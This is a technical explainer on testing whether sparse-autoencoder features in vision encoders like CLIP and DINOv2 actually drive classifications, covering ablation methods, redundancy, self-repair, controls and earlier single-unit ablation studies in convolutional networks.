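# Do interpretable sparse features explain what vision encoders do? Evidence from class discrimination and feature ablation

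## Vision encoders, sparse autoencoders and ablation

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, lists of numbers that a classifier or another model uses. Two well-known examples are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to explain how such encoders get from pixels to a class by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split an encoder's internal vectors into thousands of features. Many of these features look like visual concepts that a person could name, such as stripes or a dog's nose. The encoder's classifications may depend on these features, or the features may only describe what is present inside the encoder. Researchers test this mainly by ablation, which means removing a feature inside the network, running the rest, and seeing what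 changes.

### From patches to a class

CLIP and DINOv2 are both available as vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts an image into square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also places an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and its final value represents the whole image. In the Base size of the design, each token holds 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

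Every layer does two things to the tokens $z$ (leaving out a normalisation before each step):

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(z), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(z')$$

Attention mixes information between tokens, so a patch's token soon carries information from the rest of the picture. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token, so the token is a running sum. A researcher can therefore subtract something from it at one layer and run the later layers on what remains.

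The encoder itself outputs no class. Something has to read one off its vectors, and there are two usual ways to do so.

CLIP allows zero-shot classification. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder together with a text encoder, so that an image and its own text get vectors pointing in similar directions while mismatched pairs do not. To classify a new image, the text encoder turns each class name, set in a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", into a vector $t_c$. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector $v$:

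$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \; \frac{v \cdot t_c}{\|v\|\,\|t_c\|}$$

This is called "zero-shot" classification because it doesn't require training a classifier on labelled examples of the classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. Using the template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

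The alternative is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's outputs for labelled images. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so predicting classes from it requires a probe or something similar. CLIP can be used with both methods, and Radford and colleagues found that its zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below the probe's on most datasets. Both classifiers are linear and use the same image representation, so the gap means that the representation contains class information that the zero-shot classifier doesn't use.

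### Why single units are hard to interpret

Single units of a network (neurons or channels) are poor places to look for concepts because most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires for both cellphones and rulers. The common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a direction (a particular combination of many units), and each unit takes part in many concepts.

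An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ (here, one token at one layer) into a long list of nonnegative numbers $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

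ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, and $z_k$ is the amount of it in this token. A feature is the pair of the two, and all the directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero, so that each token uses only a few features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The TopK variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations, which sets the sparsity directly and avoids shrinking the remaining activations.

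Pach and colleagues found that SAE features have much higher monosemanticity scores than the original units. The score is the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly the images activate the unit or feature. In each CLIP layer they examined, the best unit scored 0.01. The best feature of an SAE with no more features than the layer has units scored between 0.57 and 0.86, so the gain does not come only from having more features. The score relies on another network, DINOv2, to measure similarity, but when people were shown two sets of images, they picked the higher-scoring set as the more focused one in 79% of cases.

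This cleanliness has a price. The SAE never rebuilds the activation exactly, and the part it leaves out is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. Written out in full, a token is

$$x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_k z_k d_k + \varepsilon$$

The size of $\varepsilon$ varies considerably. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on a middle layer of DINOv2 and a late layer of SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is trained on images and text. Both left about 10% of the variance unexplained, but they needed many active features to do so, 552 per token on DINOv2 and 223 on SigLIP. Pach and colleagues allowed 20 active features on CLIP and recovered 66.8% of the variance. With a single active feature, they recovered 31.3%.

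Neither term of the loss involves classes, human concepts or the encoder's later layers. An SAE learns whatever directions reconstruct the activation using few active features. Some of these directions turn out to look meaningful, but the training does not establish whether the encoder uses them.

### Naming a feature

An SAE's features are initially identified only by index, so researchers usually name a feature by running many images through the encoder, collecting those on which the feature is most active, and looking for what they share. Hugo Fry did this in 2024 with one of the first SAEs on CLIP's vision encoder. He trained it on the class token alone, and about 26 features were active per image. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, used most of Fry's settings but trained on every token of the image.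 Their SAE has 49,152 features, 64 for each of the 768 numbers in a token. Because it gives an activation for each patch, they could also show where in the picture a feature responds. One feature was active on the relevant regions of two very different pictures of hens, and another responded to the printed word MILK.

Feature names based on top images deserve some caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs on CLIP with SAEs whose weights were random. It found clearer concepts among some trained features in two of the four layers, but many in the other two stayed ambiguous. There is also no agreed metric to replace visual judgment. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard interpretability metrics for vision SAEs and found that they do not correlate with one another.

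One statistic needs no naming at all. Label entropy, which Lim and colleagues adopted from Fry, measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over the classes of a labelled dataset. Add up the feature's activation on the images of each class, divide by the total to get a share $p_c$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

A feature that fires only on goldfish has a single share of 1, so its entropy is 0, since $\log 1 = 0$. A feature that fires equally on goldfish, zebras, taxis and teapots has a share of 0.25 for each class and an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ (with natural logarithms). If 70% of a feature's activity is on zebras and 10% is on each of the other three classes, its entropy is about 0.94.

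A low-entropy feature is typical of one or a few classes. The class selectivity index, an older measure for single units, serves a similar purpose. High entropy is harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues found that some high-entropy features capture a style that many classes share, while others, especially those that fire rarely and weakly, have no recognisable meaning. A feature for dogs in general would also have high entropy on ImageNet, because each breed is a separate class there.

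### Two ways to remove a feature

Researchers ablate SAE features in two ways, and the methods differ in what happens to the reconstruction error.

One is to replace the layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, after setting the unwanted features to zero. With a mask $m_k$ that is 0 for a removed feature and 1 for a kept one, the later layers receive

$$x' = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_k m_k z_k d_k$$

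Masking also drops the error $\varepsilon$, so the encoder's output changes even when the mask removes no features. The size of the change depends on the SAE. In Lim and colleagues' masking experiment on CLIP, ImageNet accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations and 64.82% with every feature kept. (A footnote mentions adding the error back, but the two figures would be equal if the error were fully restored.) The loss can be far larger in other networks. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in the language model GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE, its performance fell to the level expected from 10% of the original training compute.

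The other way starts from the original activation and subtracts only the contribution of the feature $i$ under study:

$$x' = x - z_i d_i = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{k \neq i} z_k d_k + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting a feature's contribution from the layer's activations leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Any change in the output is therefore due to the removal, and nothing changes if the feature is inactive. Li subtracts the feature on every token of the layer at once and measures how much the encoder's output changes. Some researchers get the same result by splicing the SAE into the network and carrying the error along as a separate term, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for language models.

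Subtracting a feature from a layer can give a different result from replacing the layer with a reconstruction that lacks the feature. Suppose a linear classifier reads the edited layer directly and gives an image a zebra score of 10, of which a stripes feature contributes 4, the other features 5 and the reconstruction error 1. Subtracting the stripes feature lowers the score by 4, to 6. Replacing the layer with a reconstruction that lacks stripes lowers it by 5, to 5, because the reconstruction also omits the error. The full reconstruction scores 9, so measuring from there gives a fall of 4 again. An experiment that uses replacement therefore needs the full reconstruction as its baseline. Even with that baseline, the two methods can disagree when more layers follow, because those layers are not linear and may respond differently when the error term is missing.

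But subtraction can make a feature look less important than the concept it represents. If the SAE captures only part of the evidence for stripes, the rest stays in $\varepsilon$ after the ablation. The problem is worse in experiments that keep a few features and remove all others, because the intact error term could support the prediction by itself.

Ablation studies also differ in whether they retrain the classifier after removing features. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear probe on the features of a video encoder, removed the 50 features with the largest weights, and reapplied the same probe. Accuracy fell from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features had almost no effect. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, instead subtracted groups of features from CLIP's tokens and trained new probes on what was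 left. Reusing a probe tests whether that classifier relied on the removed features. A new probe can learn to use other evidence, so its accuracy shows how much usable information remains.

### What counts as an explanation

When an encoder's classifier correctly labels a photograph "zebra" and an SAE has a feature that appears to represent stripes, three different claims about the encoder and the SAE are easy to confuse.

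The weakest claim is that stripes can be read from the encoder, which a linear probe can establish by telling striped from plain images using the encoder's vectors. A different claim is that the stripes feature separates classes, meaning that it fires on zebras and little else, and has low label entropy. Neither claim explains how the image got its label. An explanation requires that the prediction depend on the feature, so that the zebra score falls, or the label changes, when a researcher removes the feature and leaves the rest alone.

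The features that align most closely with a probe can differ from those that most affect a model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) shows this in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to deceive while judging factual statements true or false. The study ranked SAE features by how closely they align with a linear probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top lists shared only about 12% of their features. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for a random set. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output more than removing the shared ones did. The probe was largely picking up information that the model's answer did not depend on.

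The same result could also occur in vision encoders. A researcher can compute a probe's accuracy or a feature's label entropy from the stored activations of a single layer, without running any later layers, so neither measure is enough to determine whether those layers use the feature.

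## What removing a feature can and cannot prove

Ablating a feature has an advantage over looking at its top images because the result can contradict the hypothesis. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that interpretability researchers often don't say what result would count against their hypotheses, and assume without checking that a single neuron's properties matter to the network's behaviour. An ablation can count against the claim that a stripes feature explains the label "zebra", provided the researcher has first decided what removing the feature should change and what to compare the removal with.

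### Necessity and sufficiency

Let $F$ be the set of all SAE features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ remain. A convenient output is the margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of its closest rival, because the label stands as long as the margin is positive. For a feature or group of features $A$, the two quantities of interest are

$$\text{necessity}(A) = v(F) - v(F \setminus A), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(A) = v(A) - v(\varnothing)$$

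The necessity of a feature set $A$ is how much the output drops when $A$ is removed, and its sufficiency is how much the output rises when only $A is restored after all features have been removed. For the predicted label, $A$ is necessary if removing it changes the label, and sufficient if keeping only $A$ preserves the label. A test of sufficiency should also report $v(\varnothing)$, the output with all features removed, because almost any $A$ looks sufficient when the reconstruction error is left intact and already supports the label by itself.

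Neither property implies the other. Suppose that features for stripes, mane and muzzle each contribute 1 to the zebra margin, and that the total has to exceed a threshold:

| Zebra margin | All three present | One removed | Only one kept | Each feature is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1+a_2+a_3-0.5$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | sufficient, not necessary |
| $a_1+a_2+a_3-1.5$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | neither |
| $a_1+a_2+a_3-2.5$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | necessary, not sufficient |

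### When several features carry the same evidence

If three features each add 1 to a class score and the model assigns the label when the total exceeds 1.5, removing any one feature leaves a margin of 0.5 and the label stays the same. Removing two leaves a margin of −0.5 and the label changes. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time and records accuracy on such images will therefore find no effect for any of the three, although together they decide the label. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this to a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

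Removing any one feature lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.5, so measuring the margin gives each feature a score of 1. Accuracy misses this effect because it changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary. Injecting a feature also helps, as Mueller recommends. On an image where only the mane feature is active, the margin is −0.5. Adding the stripes feature raises it to 0.5 and changes the label to "zebra".

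The margin does not fully solve the problem, because the response can level off. If the score were the largest of the three contributions instead of their sum, removing one or even two features would leave it at 1. Mueller considers additive contributions more common than full redundancy in neural networks. If so, most features would be detectable, but their contributions rarely add exactly, because normalisation in the later layers makes features interact.

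A continuous score can also change without changing the ranking of the classes. For example, multiplying every class score by 0.9 shrinks the margin by a tenth but doesn't change the order. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, saw a similar effect when they removed blocks from MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba, another way of mixing tokens. Removing its last attention block lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points on 50,000 ImageNet images, but raised the average probability of the correct class. They therefore also recorded the correct class's rank, which does not depend on the scale of the scores.

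The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with redundancy by averaging a feature's contribution over all the sets it could join. With $n$ features it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Let $v$ be 1 if the label is "zebra" and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 1.5. If we add the features back in a random order, the label becomes "zebra" when we add the second one. Each feature comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, whereas single ablation gave 0. The other two thresholds in the table also give 1/3 for every feature. The Shapley value therefore divides credit among the features but doesn't show whether removing any one of them would change the label.

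Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used random orderings to estimate the values for the 17,216 filters (channels) of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. For the four single classes examined, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also hurt recognition more than removing those ranked highest by single ablation.

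*MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based framework for redundancy, extends the idea to SAE features by masking all but a chosen set and measuring what one more feature adds. It assumes that a feature that adds nothing to a small set will add nothing to a larger one, on the grounds that SAE features combine almost additively. In the zebra example, the assumption holds for the margin, where stripes always adds 1. It fails for the label, because stripes alone doesn't change the label but stripes and mane together decide it.

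### What to put in the feature's place

Subtracting a feature sets its activation to zero, but a researcher can choose any replacement value $r$:

$$x' = x + (r - z_i)\,d_i$$

The usual alternatives to setting a feature to zero are replacing it with its mean over many images and resampling, which replaces it with its value on another image. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for ordinary units, so the choice matters a great deal for them.

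Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the input, which is what an ablation is meant to do. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way they never did in training. To limit spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

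$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No constant carries information about the input, so any damage a constant does beyond that of the optimal one must be spoofing. In the language model GPT-2-small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the apparent importance of those attention heads and MLP layers under zero ablation therefore came from the replacement value.

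Zero ablation is easier to justify for SAE features, because they are normally zero. Mueller calls zero ablation unprincipled but makes an exception for them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares two matched inputs and places every replacement value on a scale where +1 is the original activation, −1 is the activation on the other input, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a unit has the value 8 on a zebra and 2 on a horse. The midpoint is 5, so setting the unit to zero puts it at −1.67, well beyond its value on the horse. If an SAE feature has the value 8 on the zebra and 0 on the horse, setting it to zero puts it at exactly −1, its value on the horse.

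A normal value for one feature can still be abnormal in combination with the rest. If stripes and mane fire together on every zebra photograph, removing stripes produces an activation that no photograph produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Let the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, and take two points on its edge, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Replacing values with the mean can also produce an unnatural activation. Mueller cites a pair of neurons whose activations lie on a circle, so that their mean is at the centre, where no natural activations occur.

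Grant and colleagues also found that SAE reconstructions in a language model depart from its natural activations. This is harmless if the later layers do not respond to the difference. But if the reconstructions activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. Repeating an ablation with a different replacement value gives some protection against this. In MambaVision, Kousar and Zia found that the order of 12 blocks by damage was almost the same with mean replacement as with resampling (a rank correlation of 0.96).

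### Self-repair

In the zebra example, the mane and muzzle features contribute the same amount whether or not the stripes feature is present. In self-repair, later parts of the network change what they contribute after the removal, which makes up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this in a language model, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers of several models, though the repair was imperfect and noisy.

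Self-repair hides the importance of the parts that do the repairing as well as that of the part removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eight attention heads in GPT-2-small that are known to act as backups for three primary heads. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much their effect grew once the three primary heads were removed raised this to 94%.

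Ahmad and colleagues dispute that later units switch on to compensate when an earlier one is removed. In their account, some later units always counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, and this opposition disappears along with the signal. Suppose a unit adds 4 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 and the network appears to have compensated for the missing 1. They tested 81 directions in four language models and found 68 whose contribution varied linearly with the upstream signal. Of these, 52 worked against the signal and 16 passed it on. On either account, a single ablation understates the removed part's contribution.

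The evidence from vision models is less direct. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 of a CLIP encoder with their means and let the later layers respond. Accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. When they replaced only what the same neurons send to the output through later attention heads, and held everything else fixed, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the gap to self-repair. That is plausible, but the two interventions also affect different routes through the network, and the experiment does not identify which parts compensate. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) found attention heads with a clear visual role whose removal changed little, and suggested the same cause without testing it.

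Kousar and Zia removed blocks in groups. Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, 7 times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Across three model sizes and both block types, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. They call this the analogue of self-repair, but simple redundancy produces the same pattern. In the zebra example, the separate losses add up to zero, but the joint removal loses the whole label. Some measurements on neurons and whole blocks in vision models are therefore consistent with self-repair, but none of these three experiments removed SAE features.

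### A fair comparison

A drop in the zebra score after removing the stripe feature means little unless we compare it with the drop from removing other features. The easiest comparison is with features drawn at random from the dictionary, but it is badly biased because most features are inactive on any given image. In the SigLIP autoencoder described earlier, 223 of 6,144 features are active on an average token, so a random set of 50 would include about two active ones. Subtracting the other 48 changes nothing, so almost any set of features chosen for being active on zebras will seem important by comparison.

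A fair control is active on the same images and makes an equally large change. When a feature $i$ is subtracted from every token $t$, the size of the change is

$$\|\Delta_i\| = \|d_i\| \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t z_{t,i}^2}$$

For each tested feature, the researcher can look for another with a similar $\|\Delta\|$ on the same photographs, spread over a similar number of tokens. If removing the stripes feature lowers the zebra score much more than removing its match does, the difference cannot come from activity or size. If the two drops are equal, the match may also be evidence for the class, as a mane feature would be. It therefore helps to add a control with no meaning, such as a random direction of the same length.

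Kousar and Zia built a control of this kind for whole blocks. They shuffled the channels of the change that ablating a block makes to each token, which keeps the change's size and location but destroys its relation to what the block computed. Removing the most damaging block in the smallest MambaVision lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and the shuffled version lowered it by 1.29. Any change of that size at that point does similar damage, yet an ordinary ablation study would have ranked this block as the network's most important. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the same control distinguished real from shuffled damage in seven of twelve layers. Removing whole groups of blocks from MambaVision also reduced accuracy much more than the control did. Even when the shuffling was coordinated between blocks, so that their changes still lined up, the loss from the shuffled groups was only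 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their separate effects.

The control needs checking as well. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change caused a 10.1-point drop and the real ablation only a 1.4-point drop, probably because shuffling moves large values into channels that normally hold small ones. Kousar and Zia also tested a control on MambaVision that flips signs at random but keeps every channel's magnitude, and the results were similar to shuffling. A single random draw can be misleading. For one block of Swin-T, another transformer, the estimated difference between real and shuffled damage fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten.

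The size of an intervention does not alone determine its effect. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the language model Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. The SAE features were ranked by how their activations vary with the answer. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked feature was an intervention only a quarter as large, but it raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. This feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer, so a study that counts only decreases would have missed its effect.

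### Features that never fire

Nobody knows the true features of a real encoder, so an ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret. A toy model avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 sparse inputs into 8 numbers and then reconstruct them. The network represented 22 of the inputs well and did not represent the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8 numbers and matched each of the 22 true directions to the closest SAE direction, ignoring sign.

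In the better SAE, which allows 4 active features per input, each of the 22 true directions had a matching feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, the usual bar for calling a feature recovered. Removing the matched feature usually affected mainly the target output, which in the median case fell 169 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. But for two directions, removing the matched feature had no effect, even though its cosine similarity was above 0.9999.

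Bal calls these matches "causally inert", meaning that the SAE feature never fires when the true feature is present, so there is nothing to remove, not that it fires without effect. Bal traced both inert matches in a rerun of the better SAE to pairs of true features that the toy network had stored in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned a single direction for each pair, and since SAE activations cannot be negative, it fired for one member and never for the other. Forcing the activation to a negative value produced the missing member's output and hardly affected the rest. An ablation effect of zero therefore does not show that the direction is irrelevant to the output.

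Inert matches were a minority among well-recovered features. In a deliberately poor SAE, which allows 13 active features, 17 of all 22 matches (77%) were inert, but only one of the 17 passed the 0.90 bar. The paper's abstract wrongly reports this figure as up to 77% of the features that passed. In the rerun, 18 matches in the poor SAE passed and 3 of them were inert, while the better SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22. Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2-small with 83 hand-written concepts and a lower bar of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match that passed, and one of those matches was inert. The audit covered no vision encoder, but the same check is easy to apply to one by counting how often a feature fires on the images in question before removing it.

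## Removing single units from convolutional networks

Years before anyone trained an SAE on a vision encoder, researchers argued over the same question about single units in convolutional networks, the image classifiers that came before vision transformers. Some units respond mainly to one class, and the dispute was whether the network needs them to classify images. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A unit here is one filter with its whole map, so removing it deletes the response to that pattern everywhere in the image.

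### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured a unit's preference for one class with the class selectivity index, which they adapted from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one class. A unit that averages 6 on zebras and 2 on everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

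They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much worse the network did on test images. The three networks were a small fully connected one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional one trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. The early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

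Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining a network by examining its most selective units, or the images that most activate a unit, "may be misleading". They measured selectivity only for classes, and noted that selectivity for visual features such as stripes might behave differently.

Because the index compares averages, a unit can score high for one class while also firing on many images from other classes. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on every zebra image, 10 on 5% of all other images and 0 on the rest. Its means are 10 and 0.5, so its selectivity is 0.90. But with 1,000 classes of 50 images each, it fires on 50 zebra images and about 2,500 others. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed in one layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scored above 0.9.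 One AlexNet unit with a score of 0.92 looks like a monarch butterfly detector from its 60 most activating images, 59 of which show a monarch, but it did not fire at all on 72 of the 1,241 monarch images they tested. A weak link between this index and the damage from removing a unit may therefore be due to the index as much as to the network.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) responded in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring accuracy separately for each class. Their main example was a unit that responds to beds, in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, in line with the earlier finding that single units hardly matter, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and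 15 points on "bedroom". Overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies, so a 0.2-point fall is a net loss of about 73 points summed over all classes, of which these two classes contributed 38.

Removing other units had effects similar to removing the bed unit. Without a unit that fires on waterfalls, accuracy on the class "waterfall" fell by 50 points, and more than half of the units in conv5 each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

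Removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy slightly less than removing less selective ones, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it lowered accuracy more for the class each removal hurt most. Both results can hold because a unit that matters only for bedrooms and hostels cannot change an average over 365 classes much.

### The bias from taking the worst-hit class

Reporting only the worst-hit class exaggerates a unit's effect. Removing any unit tips some borderline images from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even if these changes balance out in the long run, chance will produce a net loss in some classes, and the largest of 365 chance losses can be considerable. If $m$ of a class's $n$ test images change at random, the net change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}$ images. The largest of 365 such losses lies about 2.9 standard deviations from zero, so

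$$\text{expected worst loss from chance} \approx 2.9\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{n}$$

Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. If removing a unit changes the outcome for 5% of them, then $m = 10$ and chance alone produces a worst loss of nearly 5 points. For chance to produce a 10-point loss, the outcome would have to change for nearly a quarter of the images, which is implausible for one unit that hardly affects overall accuracy. The 23-point loss for "youth hostel" is therefore well beyond chance, though some of the units just above 10 points probably have smaller true effects. The bias is worse on ImageNet, whose validation set has only 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. If 5% of outcomes changed there, chance alone would produce a worst loss of about 10 points.

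Removing the waterfall unit hurt "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring" most. This is further evidence that the damage is real, because if it were due to chance, the worst-hit classes would be unrelated to what the unit detects. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-hit class from its selectivity for each class. The classifier was right for 38% of units in networks it had not seen. Guessing evenly among the 365 classes would be right for 0.3%, although guessing only the classes that are most often worst-hit might do better.

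As a further control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations to obtain random directions and applied the same worst-class measure to them. Removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-hit class than removing a unit did. Both figures are maxima over the same classes, so the bias from taking a maximum cannot easily explain the difference.

The cumulative experiment has a weaker control. It searched for the most damaging units and compared them with units chosen without a search. The search apparently used the same images as the measurement of the damage. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call it circular analysis when the same data are used to select what to test and then to test it. The usual remedy is to choose the units on one set of images and measure their effect on another.

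Selectivity is also a poor guide to importance when importance is measured per class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of only about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the change in accuracy on the class most affected by its removal. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in accuracy, but selectivity accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, while many others were unimportant.

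### Removing units in groups

Redundancy could be one reason for the weak correlation, because it hides a unit's contribution when researchers remove only that unit. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed neurons cumulatively, in order of how much each neuron's output reveals about the class. They used small fully connected networks and averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs.

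When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a network together, removing the least informative ones first often did more harm than removing neurons at random. This result came from a difference between layers and doesn't show that informative neurons are unimportant. Neurons in the first layer detect general patterns and individually reveal little about the class, but the second layer cannot work without them. A ranking over the whole network puts these neurons at the bottom, so they are removed first. When Amjad and colleagues ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most harm. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

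Pooling units across layers does not fully explain the original result, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and found no relationship in the later ones. But they removed units one at a time, and their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained that way.

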